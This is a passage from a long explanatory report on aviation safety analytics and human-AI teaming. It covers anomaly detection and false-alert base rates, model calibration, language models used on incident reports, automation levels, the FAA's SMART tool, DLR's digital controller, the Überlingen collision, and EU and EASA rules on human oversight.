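Each detector flagged roughly the most unusual tenth of flights, about 2,500, but only 955 flights were common to their lists. ClusterAD flagged 220 of the 729 flights with severe exceedances, about three times as many as a random tenth would include. MKAD flagged 86, compared with about 71 expected by chance. The flights that look unusual are therefore largely different from those that break a safety limit.

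In one flagged landing, the crew began the approach slowly, then added power and kept it on so long that the aircraft arrived much too fast. A domain expert who reviewed the landing suggested that the crew should ideally have gone around. The exceedance system recorded only minor events because no single measurement was far over its limit, but both anomaly detectors detected the combination of measurements. MKAD also found a landing in thick fog with one autopilot engaged, although the procedure requires two.

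However, both detectors missed a landing in which the nose rose fast enough to risk striking the tail on the runway, because their inputs did not include pitch rate. Some of the flights they flagged were probably harmless, such as those with a late runway change, and others merely had corrupted data. Das and colleagues add that a mistake does not look unusual in the data if enough pilots make it.

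They had no list of truly dangerous flights, so they couldn't measure how many each method missed. Later studies sometimes have such a list. *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026) uses data from 16,000 final approaches in which experts had identified problems such as late flaps. The model trains without those labels, so they can be used to check its results.

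Supervised prediction trains a model on labelled examples of both kinds of flight so that its scores separate them as well as possible. Lin and colleagues compared nine supervised models with five anomaly detectors on nine combinations of aircraft and fault. They set each model to catch at least 10 per cent of warning flights, reasoning that ten alerts in the 100 flights before a fault give enough notice for a repair. They then measured precision, the share of alerts that were correct.

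The best supervised model, VSFormer, averaged 60 per cent. The best anomaly detector averaged 23 per cent, hardly better than the about 18 per cent an analyst would get by picking flights at random. VSFormer's results ranged from 100 per cent on one A320 fault to 29 per cent on the Boeing 787's cabin air compressor, so its average is a poor estimate of its performance on any particular system.

Labels evidently help a great deal, but they are scarcest for the worst events. It therefore makes sense to use fixed limits for known dangers, supervised models where labelled cases are plentiful, and anomaly detection for problems nobody has identified yet.

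### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Warning flights made up 18.6 per cent of Lin and colleagues' sample. Serious precursors are much rarer in everyday operations, so a larger share of alerts would be false there, even if the model's error rates stayed the same.

Suppose one flight in 10,000 carries a true precursor, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those flights and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 flights, ten carry a precursor, and the detector catches 9.5 of them on average. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,990. Of the roughly 1,009 alerts, about 0.9 per cent are true.

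In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of true cases that the detector catches and f the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, then

P(precursor given an alert) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the term f(1 − b) dominates, and even a very good detector produces mostly false alerts.

The detector in this example is still useful. An alert raises the chance of a precursor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106, and an analyst who reads only the flagged flights finds 95 per cent of the precursors by reviewing 1 per cent of flights. That may be worthwhile for an analyst who has weeks to do the review. In a cockpit, the same alert would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and pilots would have good reason to start ignoring it.

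If a second detector with the same error rates checks the 1,009 flagged flights, about nine true alerts and ten false ones remain, so nearly half are correct. This works only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently, and a faulty speed sensor, for example, could cause errors in both.

Published scores need the same treatment before they are applied to an airline. A detector with VSFormer's average precision in Lin and colleagues' sample would wrongly flag about 1.5 per cent of normal flights. If only one flight in 100 were a warning flight, about 6 per cent of its alerts would be right, instead of 60 per cent. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes flight safety events as extremely rare and evaluates a system for recognising hard landings, using data from 704 Airbus A320 flights. If hard landings are more common in that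 set than in daily traffic, the system's precision will be lower in daily use.

### What a different threshold gains and costs

An organisation can move the threshold to reduce false alerts, but it then misses more true cases. The table shows the invented detector at three settings, again for 100,000 flights with ten precursors.

| Setting | Precursors caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
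|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Loose (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | 9.9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one finds 2.5 more precursors but adds 900 false alerts, or 360 for each extra precursor. If an analyst needs 15 minutes per alert, that means 90 hours of work for each extra precursor. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 10,000 false alerts for each extra precursor, and most safety departments would find better uses for the 2,500 hours needed to review them.

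*A Decision Support System for Safer Airplane Landings* (2021) tests a model that warns of slippery runways. The model uses XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Of 200,508 landings, 5,163 were in slippery conditions. The model correctly flagged 4,740 of these and raised 28,863 false alarms, so 14 per cent of its warnings were right. Snowtams, the official notices about snow and ice on runways, correctly flagged 4,006 and raised 20,679 false alarms.

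The model caught more, but the Snowtams raised fewer false alarms, so these figures alone don't show which is better. To compare them, the researchers raised the model's threshold until it caught the same share as the Snowtams. At that threshold, the model wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the other landings, against about 11 per cent for the Snowtams, a difference of roughly 9,000 false alarms.

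Some alerts cover a period of time instead of a single flight. *On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds* (2011) describes a system that was on alert 15 per cent of the time and captured 39 per cent of the go-arounds. That is 2.6 times the share expected by chance, but most go-arounds still came without a warning.

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let B be the benefit of catching a true case, C the harm from a false alert, and p the probability that the case is real. An alert is worthwhile on average when pB > (1 − p)C, which simplifies to p > C/(B + C). If the benefit of catching a precursor is 99 times the harm from a false alert, the organisation should investigate any case whose probability of being real is above 1 per cent.

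### Checking whether 1 per cent means 1 per cent

That rule assumes that the model's probabilities are right. A probability estimate is calibrated if, among all the cases to which the model gives probability p, the event happens in a share p of them:

P(event given an estimate of p) = p.

To check whether a model is calibrated, an analyst groups past cases by their estimated probability. If the model gave 1,000 landings a 10 per cent chance of drifting off the centreline, about 100 of them should have drifted. Plotting the observed share against the estimate for each group produces a reliability curve, which lies on the diagonal when the model is calibrated. The Brier score summarises the errors as the average of (p − y)², where p is the estimated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

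A model can be calibrated and still be unable to tell a dangerous landing from a safe one, for example if it gives every landing the overall average risk of 10 per cent. Researchers usually measure the ability to tell them apart with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen dangerous landing above a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Halving every probability ruins the calibration but leaves the AUC unchanged, so a high AUC doesn't justify acting on a model's probabilities.

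Training on balanced samples is a common cause of poor calibration. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of precursor and normal flights gives a new flight a 95 per cent probability of being a precursor, or odds of 19 to 1. In real traffic the starting odds are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2 per cent. Engineers can make this correction if they know the true base rate.

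Comparing predicted with observed events is a weak check on a model when the events are very rare. If a model gives each of 100,000 flights a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event, the airline should expect ten events. Chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16, so the airline would struggle to notice if the true risk were 50% higher than the model's estimate.

Rodrigues and Creen (2026) carry out many of these checks in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Risk Forecasting in Air Traffic Control*. Their models forecast short-term risk in control facilities from workload, weather, staffing and similar inputs. The best model, which also builds decision trees in sequence, reached an AUC of 0.93 and a Brier score of 0.058, compared with 0.86 and 0.071 for a conventional regression. Recalibrating the probabilities lowered the Brier scores by about another 10 per cent.

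However, Rodrigues and Creen generated all of the data by computer, including the "incidents" that the models predict, which are simulated labels rather than records of real aircraft coming too close. The AUC therefore shows how well the model recovered patterns in the simulation. Workload, weather, sector complexity and staffing were the strongest predictors, which Rodrigues and Creen take as agreement with established theory. But they designed the dataset to have realistic correlations, so the agreement may largely reflect that design.

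They also estimate the practical value of the forecasts, using a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (true alerts / n) − (false alerts / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of cases and t is the alert threshold. At a threshold of 7 per cent, one true alert outweighs about 13 false ones. The model's net benefit peaked there at about 0.015, which Rodrigues and Creen interpret as possibly preventing 10 to 15 missed accidents per 1,000 controller sessions. That goes too far. The figure means that the model was as useful as one that correctly flagged 15 simulated incidents per 1,000 sessions with no false alarms. Whether a warning prevents anything depends on what a supervisor can do about it. The researchers accept that validation needs real operational records, and their checks would be well worth repeating on them.

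### Reporting, exposure and change

In many real datasets, the outcome recorded is whether somebody reported an event, not whether it happened. Suppose two bases of an airline have equally many unstable approaches, but crews report eight in ten at one base and two in ten at the other. A model trained on the reports will rate the first base four times as risky, and managers may criticise the crews who are most honest. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a related bias in ASRS, which over-represents hazards that people noticed and survived. An airline can partly check for uneven reporting by comparing reports with flight recordings, which don't depend on crews' willingness to report.

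Reports also do not record exposure, the number of occasions on which the event could have happened. If 60 per cent of reported incidents occurred in clear weather, clear weather may still be safer than cloud, because many more flights may have taken place in it. ASRS data cannot show whether this is so, because ASRS does not record uneventful flights.

*Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) applies this point to runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The FAA identifies a location as a problem if it has three or more incursions in a calendar year, or averages one a year over a decade. This rule doesn't account for how much traffic the location handles, and it flags places that were merely unlucky.

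If 1,000 locations each average one incursion every two years, and incursions occur independently, about 14 will have three or more in a given year by chance. The following year, those 14 will still average half an incursion each. Repainting their markings between the two years would seem to cut incursions by more than 80 per cent, even if it had no effect.

Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling each location's rate towards the overall average, most strongly where there is little traffic. In a simple version, the analyst adds the same hypothetical data, at the average rate, to every airport's record, say two incursions in 100,000 movements (takeoffs and landings). An airport with two incursions in 50,000 movements has a raw rate of 40 per million, which shrinks to (2 + 2) / 150,000, or about 27 per million. At a busy airport with six incursions in 600,000 movements, the rate rises only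 from 10 per million to about 11.

Estimates also go out of date as operations change, a problem engineers call drift. A new aircraft type, a revised procedure or a different mix of routes can change both what counts as normal and how often problems occur. If the base rate halves and nothing else changes, a calibrated estimate of 10 per cent should fall to about 5 per cent, but the model will keep producing 10 until someone recalibrates it. Testing the model on data from after the training period gives some protection. The go-around model, for example, was fitted to data from 2006–2008 and tested on data from 2009. After that, the airline has to keep repeating the calibration check.

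Acting on a model's warnings changes the data too. If a supervisor responds to a warning by opening another control position and nothing goes wrong, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. Retraining on such records could lead the model to rate dangerous conditions as safe. To avoid this, the organisation has to record what people did after each alert.

### Mistaking correlation for cause

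A model can predict an outcome well from a factor that does not cause it. In Das and colleagues' data, MKAD ranked 18 per cent of automatic landings among the most unusual tenth of flights. Crews mostly land automatically when visibility is poor. If an airline found that automatic landings were associated with trouble and discouraged them, crews would lose a very accurate way to land in fog.

Explanations of a model's output don't show what would happen if a manager changed an input. Rodrigues and Creen, for example, use SHAP values, which show how much each input contributed to a prediction. If managers roster extra controllers on days they expect to be difficult, a model may link extra staff with more incidents, and cutting staff in response would increase the risk. To estimate the effect of a change, the organisation needs a comparison, which it could get, for instance, by introducing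 the change at some facilities before others.

### Language models as readers of incident reports

Much of the evidence about causes is in prose, which is slow to read. Yiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence*, reviewed 175 studies and found that the first to use a large language model appeared in 2022. Of the 46 studies from 2024, 28 per cent used one.

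To classify a report, software gives the model the narrative, a list of permitted categories with definitions, and perhaps a few reports that people have already sorted. The model returns a category, and developers compare it with a human coder's choice. But Olsen found that human coders often disagree about the detailed causes of air traffic incidents. If a model matches the coder on 80 per cent of reports, either the model or the coder may be wrong on the rest. A fair test therefore also measures how often two people agree on the same reports.

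Judging live traffic is harder. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026), six language models classified the situation at Half Moon Bay, a Californian airport without a control tower, as nominal, warning or hazard. Their inputs included a weather report and a transcript of the pilots' radio calls. Two aircraft converging on final approach more than half a nautical mile apart count as a warning, while an aircraft on the runway with another about to land counts as a hazard. For some types of danger, including a possible runway incursion, accuracy ranged from about 0 to 1 depending on the model. An organisation therefore has to test the exact model it plans to use, and test it again whenever the supplier changes it.

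Xu and colleagues found general-purpose language models poorly suited to raw sensor readings, so their system, FlightLLM, converts readings from the last 30 seconds before touchdown into verbal descriptions. A conventional model, CatBoost, predicts whether the landing was hard. The prompt includes this prediction and examples of similar hard and normal landings, and the language model then classifies the landing and explains the cause in words. Because the recording runs up to touchdown, the system is better suited to training pilots afterwards than to warning them in flight. The language model may also write a convincing explanation for a wrong prediction, since the prompt already suggests the answer.

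### Language models that propose hazards

Mascia and colleagues' system, HaGen, proposes hazards for an analyst to consider. The analyst picks an outcome, such as "flight crew took evasive action", and can add conditions such as clear weather on final approach. A language model then produces a set of contributing factors and a short story of how they could combine. HaGen attaches the most similar ASRS reports so the analyst can check the story against real events. This could narrow the analyst's search considerably.

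The researchers used 9,964 ASRS reports and set aside a fifth of them for testing. They tried three small models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Phi-3.5. An output failed if it broke the required format, used a value that wasn't allowed or described the wrong outcome. Without examples in the prompt, Llama failed 4 per cent of the time, Phi 39 per cent and Ministral 47 per cent. Further training on 1,000 past reports raised the failure rates to between 86 and 98 per cent, largely because the models stopped producing the outcome requested.

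Mascia and colleagues chose Llama with three example reports in the prompt. It failed 13 per cent of the time, more often than without examples, but its scenarios were closer to real events. An improved version, HaGen+, removes the invalid outputs by having a separate search algorithm choose the factors, so that the language model only writes the story. Much more capable models are in wide use in late 2026, and the failure rates of these three models are weak evidence of how often newer ones would fail.

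HaGen+ ranks combinations of factors by plausibility, which is easy to mistake for probability. For each size of combination, the algorithm calculates the share of possible combinations that have occurred with the outcome at least once, then adds these shares. Suppose icing and darkness have each preceded an emergency landing, but never together. The single factors score 1 because both have a precedent, and the pair scores 0 because it has none, so the total is 1 out of a possible 2. A combination that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred 1,000 times, so an analyst who worked through the list from the top would not be dealing with the most likely hazards first.

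The test of realism is also limited. Mascia and colleagues measured how closely each scenario resembled a real report, so scenarios score higher when they stay near what people already know. They acknowledge that a scenario can be plausible without resembling any past report, and that expert ratings would capture this. In a more demanding test, a model would propose hazards using only the reports up to a certain date. Experts could then rate its proposals alongside those of human analysts, without knowing which were which, and check how many appeared in later reports. HaGen also leaves out the fields about a second aircraft, to keep the prompts short, so it isn't yet suited to studying midair collisions.

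## Dividing tasks and authority between operator and AI

If a thunderstorm closes both an airliner's destination and its planned alternative, the crew has to find somewhere else to land. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European research project HAIKU, puts this at 12 to 15 minutes' work. The crew has to consider fuel, runways, the airline's maintenance contracts and the passengers' onward journeys. At 450 knots the aircraft covers about 90 to 110 nautical miles in that time, and some airports may drop out of reach.

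HAIKU's researchers built an assistant called COMBI that finds up to three suitable airports in less than a minute. The crew can query the selection before choosing an airport. The pilots remain in charge, but COMBI has already made much of the decision by choosing which airports to list.

### Four stages of one decision

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks shared by people and machines into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Their main point was that a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had used a similar scheme but treated gathering and integrating information as one dimension.

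In the diversion, gathering means collecting weather reports, runway data and fuel readings. Pilots can do this by radio and from charts, or a system can do it continuously. Analysis turns the data into predictions, such as how much fuel will remain on arrival at each airport. Choosing means selecting one airport, and acting means entering the new route and telling air traffic control. COMBI automates most of the first two stages and part of the third, but the crew makes the final choice and flies the aircraft.

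A mistake in an early stage limits what people can do later. If a data feed wrongly lists a runway as closed, the system removes that airport before the crew sees the shortlist. Pilots who know the region may notice that it is missing. Others would be more likely to notice if the display also listed the nearest rejected airports and the reason for rejecting each.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers judge a division of work first by its effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, skills and complacency, and then by how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. By these criteria, automating the fuel calculation is easy to defend, since it saves work and the crew can check the result against the gauges. Automating the choice of airport is harder to defend because of Meehl's "broken leg" cases, in which a person knows a relevant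 fact that the system leaves out. The crew may know, for example, that a sick passenger needs a particular hospital.

### Approving a suggestion and vetoing one

Sheridan had earlier described ten degrees of automation. At the lowest, the person does everything. As the levels rise, the computer lists all the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one, and then carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the next level, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time. Above that, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, always at first and only sometimes at higher levels. At the highest, it acts without involving the person.

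Moving from approval to veto changes what happens when the controller is busy. A suggestion that needs approval has no effect if the controller doesn't respond, but one that takes effect unless vetoed goes ahead without anyone having checked it.

HAIKU's assistant for airport towers sequences the aircraft waiting to use a single runway. It changes the sequence when, for example, an arriving aircraft flies faster than expected and no longer leaves room for a departure. The new sequence takes effect unless the controller vetoes it within a short time. This default may well be the safer one here, since the old sequence has become unworkable. The same default would be poor for a diversion, because flying on for another minute rarely does much harm, while diverting to the wrong airport might.

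### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with the user. The table of the six categories follows the HAIKU paper and the descriptions that EASA (2026) gave to a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur.

| Level | What the AI system does | Who decides | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the person in gathering and analysing information | The person | The person, who also takes every action |
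| 1B | Helps the person choose | The person | The person, who also takes every action |
| 2A (cooperation) | Carries out tasks towards the person's own goal, following a fixed division of work | The person directs; the system may decide details | The person |
| 2B (collaboration) | Works towards a shared goal, takes initiative and negotiates | Both, and the division can change during the task | The person |
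| 3A | Runs the operation | The system | The person, by exception |
| 3B | Runs the operation | The system | Nobody, during the operation |

EASA also has a level 0 for systems that process information without any link to a decision.

The HAIKU paper treats the step from level 2A to level 2B as the break with today's cockpits. At 2B, the person and the system need a shared picture of the situation, which 2A doesn't require, and they must be able to change strategy and reassign tasks in real time. When the paper appeared in 2025, no AI system in civil aviation worked this way with pilots or other front-line staff.

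A level is a useful label for a regulator, but it doesn't fully describe a system. HAIKU classes its runway assistant as 2A, the level for systems that complete tasks on the operator's demand, but the assistant will change the runway order if the controller stays silent. COMBI falls between 2A and 2B, although the crew makes the final choice and the system's worst failures would probably come from the information stages. An airline or control centre buying either system would learn more from a description of each stage, including what happens if the person does nothing, than from the level.

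### SMART: advice for traffic managers

A clear current example of an advisory system is the Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which the FAA began using around Washington on 21 September 2026. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest changes to routes and schedules. Traffic managers use it to balance the flow of flights across the airspace, while controllers continue to keep individual aircraft safely apart without it.

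In *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, Ryan (2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre then sends its own recommendations to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them. In the terms of the 2000 model, SMART heavily automates information gathering and analysis, suggests a choice, and leaves the action to people.

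According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations rather than to improve safety. A bad recommendation is therefore more likely to waste fuel than to cause a collision. It could still affect safety indirectly, because rerouting flights changes how much traffic controllers along the new route must handle.

The FAA had planned a 90-day validation period, but on 10 November, 50 days in, it extended SMART to all 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. By then, Ryan reports, the system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying in total. The figures don't show how many recommendations local managers rejected, or whether the new routes made more work for controllers.

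Several groups have objected. More than two dozen lawmakers wrote to the FAA on 9 October that they had seen no safety evaluations or test reports, and had heard that front-line staff learned of the launch a few days beforehand or not at all (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing the system. House Democrats then requested a government audit. One of their concerns was that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*.

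That last worry fits a language model better than the predictive system the FAA describes, though a forecast can also be badly wrong. There is also no good reason to connect SMART with the five-hour national ground stop of 13 November, which CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* attributes to a telecommunications fault. The objection about testing is much stronger. At a House hearing on 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that the agency was still validating the tool with airlines and had assigned a safety officer to the project. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, Bedford named no benchmarks when asked which ones would show that SMART was ready to expand.

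Bedford also gave the example of a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert. Bedford said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around it. This is plausible, but nobody tested the tool's advice during that storm.

The FAA's main safeguard is that people review every recommendation. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence built SMART, told KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the human operator is "the decider". But additional reviewers help less if they defer to earlier ones. Suppose the Washington specialists, the command centre and the local manager each catch 70 per cent of bad recommendations. If they check independently, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent, get through. If the second and third reviewers accept whatever the first has approved, 30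 per cent get through. Local managers are probably the most valuable check, since they know things about their staff and airspace that the specialists in Washington don't.

### A digital controller that gives instructions

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has gone much further with its Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC). An air traffic controller works in a sector, a block of airspace with a declared limit on traffic, and usually shares it with a second controller who plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Europe is about 700 controllers short, according to *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* by Böhm, Meier and colleagues. DLR therefore wants one person to be able to run a busy sector.

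Researchers first gave a single air traffic controller more assistance tools. In simulations, that controller could handle up to 80 per cent of the sector's declared capacity, but the large number of tools created extra work, so the researchers designed a digital controller that issues commands directly to aircraft. It handles the flights within its capabilities. The human controller handles the rest and oversees the flights that the system is guiding.

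DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that, in simulation, human and digital controllers together managed up to 25 per cent more traffic than the sector's maximum. That figure is the best result rather than the typical one. A second announcement, DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, adds that European controllers took part and handled the traffic "safely and efficiently". Neither announcement gives the number of participants, how often aircraft came too close, or the controllers' workload. The finding is promising on capacity but provides very little evidence about safety.

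The extra capacity also creates a problem if the digital controller fails, because one person would suddenly have to manage a sector at 125 per cent of its limit. That is more than one and a half times the load a single controller managed with assistance tools in DLR's earlier simulations. An organisation that wanted to use the full 25 per cent would need a way to shed traffic quickly, a second controller on call, or a backup system that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first.

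Supervision is difficult even when everything works. Böhm and colleagues tested two prototype displays with four controllers and six air traffic experts. Participants looked at a still picture of the traffic, dealt with a request from the digital controller, and then tried to spot what had changed in the picture. They noticed 67 per cent of the changes with one display and 63 per cent with the other, taking nearly 14 seconds on average.

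Participants spotted 88 to 100 per cent of changes when two aircraft were in conflict, but only 38 to 56 per cent when an aircraft had asked for a more direct route. The study used ten participants and still pictures, so it can't establish how controllers would perform at work. The results do suggest that people may lose track of routine changes first, and a controller who takes over in an emergency needs to know about those as well. The time people take to notice changes also matters when setting the length of a veto period, because someone who needs 14 seconds to notice a change can't object to it within ten.

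### When the person and the machine disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled the centre's visual conflict warning. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend.

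Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued their own commands. These systems exchange signals so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The Russian crew's system commanded a climb, and the Boeing's a descent. The Russian crew followed the controller, who didn't know about either command and repeated the instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

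Either instruction would probably have prevented the accident if everyone had followed it, but the crews had no clear rule for choosing between them because international guidance at the time was ambiguous. A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while the aircraft's system was commanding a climb.

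It is now clear that the pilot follows the collision-avoidance command, even when it conflicts with the controller's instructions. The International Federation of Airworthiness cites ICAO's manual on these systems, which expects pilots to depart from a controller's instructions at times to follow such commands. The controller's radar picture updates at intervals and may show the conflict too late, whereas the onboard system tracks the encounter from one fraction of a second to the next.

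The rule works only if pilots obey it. If each crew obeys with probability q, independently of the other, both obey with probability q². When q is 95 per cent, both crews obey in about 90 per cent of encounters. If only one crew obeys, its manoeuvre is often enough when the other aircraft flies straight on, but may not be when the other moves the wrong way. Pilots who use their own judgement during an encounter can therefore make the system ineffective even when it is working properly on both aircraft. An airline can check whether its crews obey by comparing each command with the recorded climb or descent.

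A reasonable priority rule depends on how much time there is, whether the operator or the machine has better information, and how well the machine has been tested in that kind of situation. Machine priority suits collision avoidance because the task is narrow, there are only seconds to act, and engineers have tested the logic on enormous numbers of simulated encounters. The case for it is weaker in a diversion, where there is time for questions and the crew may be better informed than the system.

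The digital controller brings the Überlingen problem back in another form, because a human and a machine can both instruct aircraft in the same sector. One arrangement Böhm and colleagues discussed splits the sector by height. The digital controller guides everything above about 36,500 feet and hands over what it can't solve. Participants liked the clear division but found a rigid boundary cumbersome in emergencies, when the human has to act fast. A workable rule would probably let the human take over any aircraft immediately and stop the digital controller from instructing that aircraft from then on. It would also have to stop either of them from countermanding a collision-avoidance command.

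### What the law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) try to make this duty concrete. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and consider it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. To intervene, the overseer must understand when action is necessary and have enough control to take it. Without this understanding and control, oversight makes people responsible for harm they can't prevent and creates an illusion of control.

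Under Gaube and colleagues' demanding definition of oversight, a controller who notices two thirds of the changes in a sector is overseeing it only in part, whatever their job description. They therefore argue for several layers of oversight. One person corrects single outputs as they appear, others look for patterns over weeks and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. For the digital controller, those reviewing patterns over weeks could find a type of request that people regularly miss, which the controller on duty cannot see.

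The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, so many of the detailed duties for aircraft and air traffic systems will come from aviation rules. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a first proposal for these rules, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI based on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to EASA, the specifications should be used first in the areas of aviation that Article 108 names, and could later extend to others.

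In June 2026 the agency followed this with a draft of its third guidance paper on AI and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft, which is guidance rather than law, adds level 3, including operations in which the person is far away or absent. It also covers more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

At the Kuala Lumpur conference in September, EASA told other authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested asking whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It also proposed a test for AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if people rely on the output without that check. This discourages organisations from using a nominal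 human reviewer to avoid proving that a tool works, because the reviewer would have to repeat the whole check.

In the United States, which has no general federal law like the AI Act, authority rests on existing aviation law and the conditions the FAA attaches to each tool. For SMART, the FAA has said that the software runs separately from controllers' systems and that local managers may reject its suggestions. These limits are sensible, but the agency set them itself and could change them. The main outside pressure has come from members of Congress, who have asked for the safety assessments and performance standards behind the decision to expand.

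### Turning principles into requirements

Designers need more detail than the phrase "meaningful oversight" provides. The HAIKU project tried to supply it with 165 requirements in eight areas, ranging from human-centred design to whether the organisation is ready for the system. The requirements draw on seven decades of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other.

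Many of these concerns come from older automation. In the 1980s the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job can increase the need for training. Operators spend most of their time watching, but must take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle, with less recent practice than before. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* applies this to AI by calling for realistic simulations in which the system sometimes fails or becomes unavailable, so that crews can practise recovering.

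With AI, operators also need explanations in operational terms. A tower controller given a new runway order can check the explanation "The arriving aircraft is faster than expected, so the gap before it is too short for a take-off" against the radar, and doesn't need to know which parts of a neural network produced the order. According to the paper, incident-reporting systems will probably also need new categories for errors that arise between people and AI. Without them, an analyst looking for such errors a few years later would find them scattered under "pilot error" and "equipment".

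Some requirements concern the person's interests as well as their performance. HAIKU's third prototype, FOCUS, supports a single pilot who has been startled by a sudden event, such as a lightning strike. Sensors measure the pilot's heart rate, breathing and skin, and a model infers whether the pilot is startled. The system also tracks the pilot's eyes and highlights the instrument that the emergency procedure calls for next. The pilot can switch the system off at any time. In two simulations with airline pilots, FOCUS helped them regain control of the situation. But pilots may reasonably worry about who keeps the recordings, since they need a medical certificate to fly and the data might suggest a health problem.

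HAIKU's teams applied the list of requirements to the three prototypes and found the list usable at different stages of design, which is evidence that designers can work with it. This doesn't show that the resulting systems are safer, which would require comparing them with systems built without the list.

### Teammate or tool

EASA's second guidance paper on machine learning, published in 2024, named level 2 "human-AI teaming" and listed shared operational authority among the challenges it had to address. DLR calls its digital controller a "team member". The case for such language is that it draws attention to requirements that ordinary tools don't have. A controller who shares a sector with a machine that instructs aircraft has to know what the machine will do next and be able to hand work back and forth with it.

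The Flight Safety Foundation objects to the word because users may credit the system with abilities it lacks. People who think of it as a colleague may also misjudge its limits and overlook what it does better than any colleague. The foundation recommends telling users plainly that AI is a decision-support tool. It presents this as an insight from the discussions at its 2026 forum, not as a consensus among the participating organisations.

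A display that people like working with doesn't necessarily keep them better informed. Böhm and colleagues' experiment compared a more conventional list of flights with a display in the form of a robot, meant to suggest a human partner. Participants rated the robot display higher, at 6.6 out of 10 against 5.5, but noticed slightly fewer changes with it. Ten people are too few for that difference to mean much, and the robot display also included a copy of the radar picture, which may be why they preferred it.

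The word "tool" can also mislead. It suits SMART, whose output does nothing until someone acts on it, but it suits the digital controller badly because that system instructs aircraft without waiting for approval. A supervisor who thinks of the controller as a passive instrument may be slow to notice what it has done. EASA has been moving towards narrower terms, and its 2026 documents call level 2 "cooperation" and "collaboration". Evaluators can test systems against the definitions of these terms. Collaboration, for example, requires a shared picture of the situation, so a system whose supervisors miss a third of its changes has not yet achieved it.

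## Trust, complacency and automation bias

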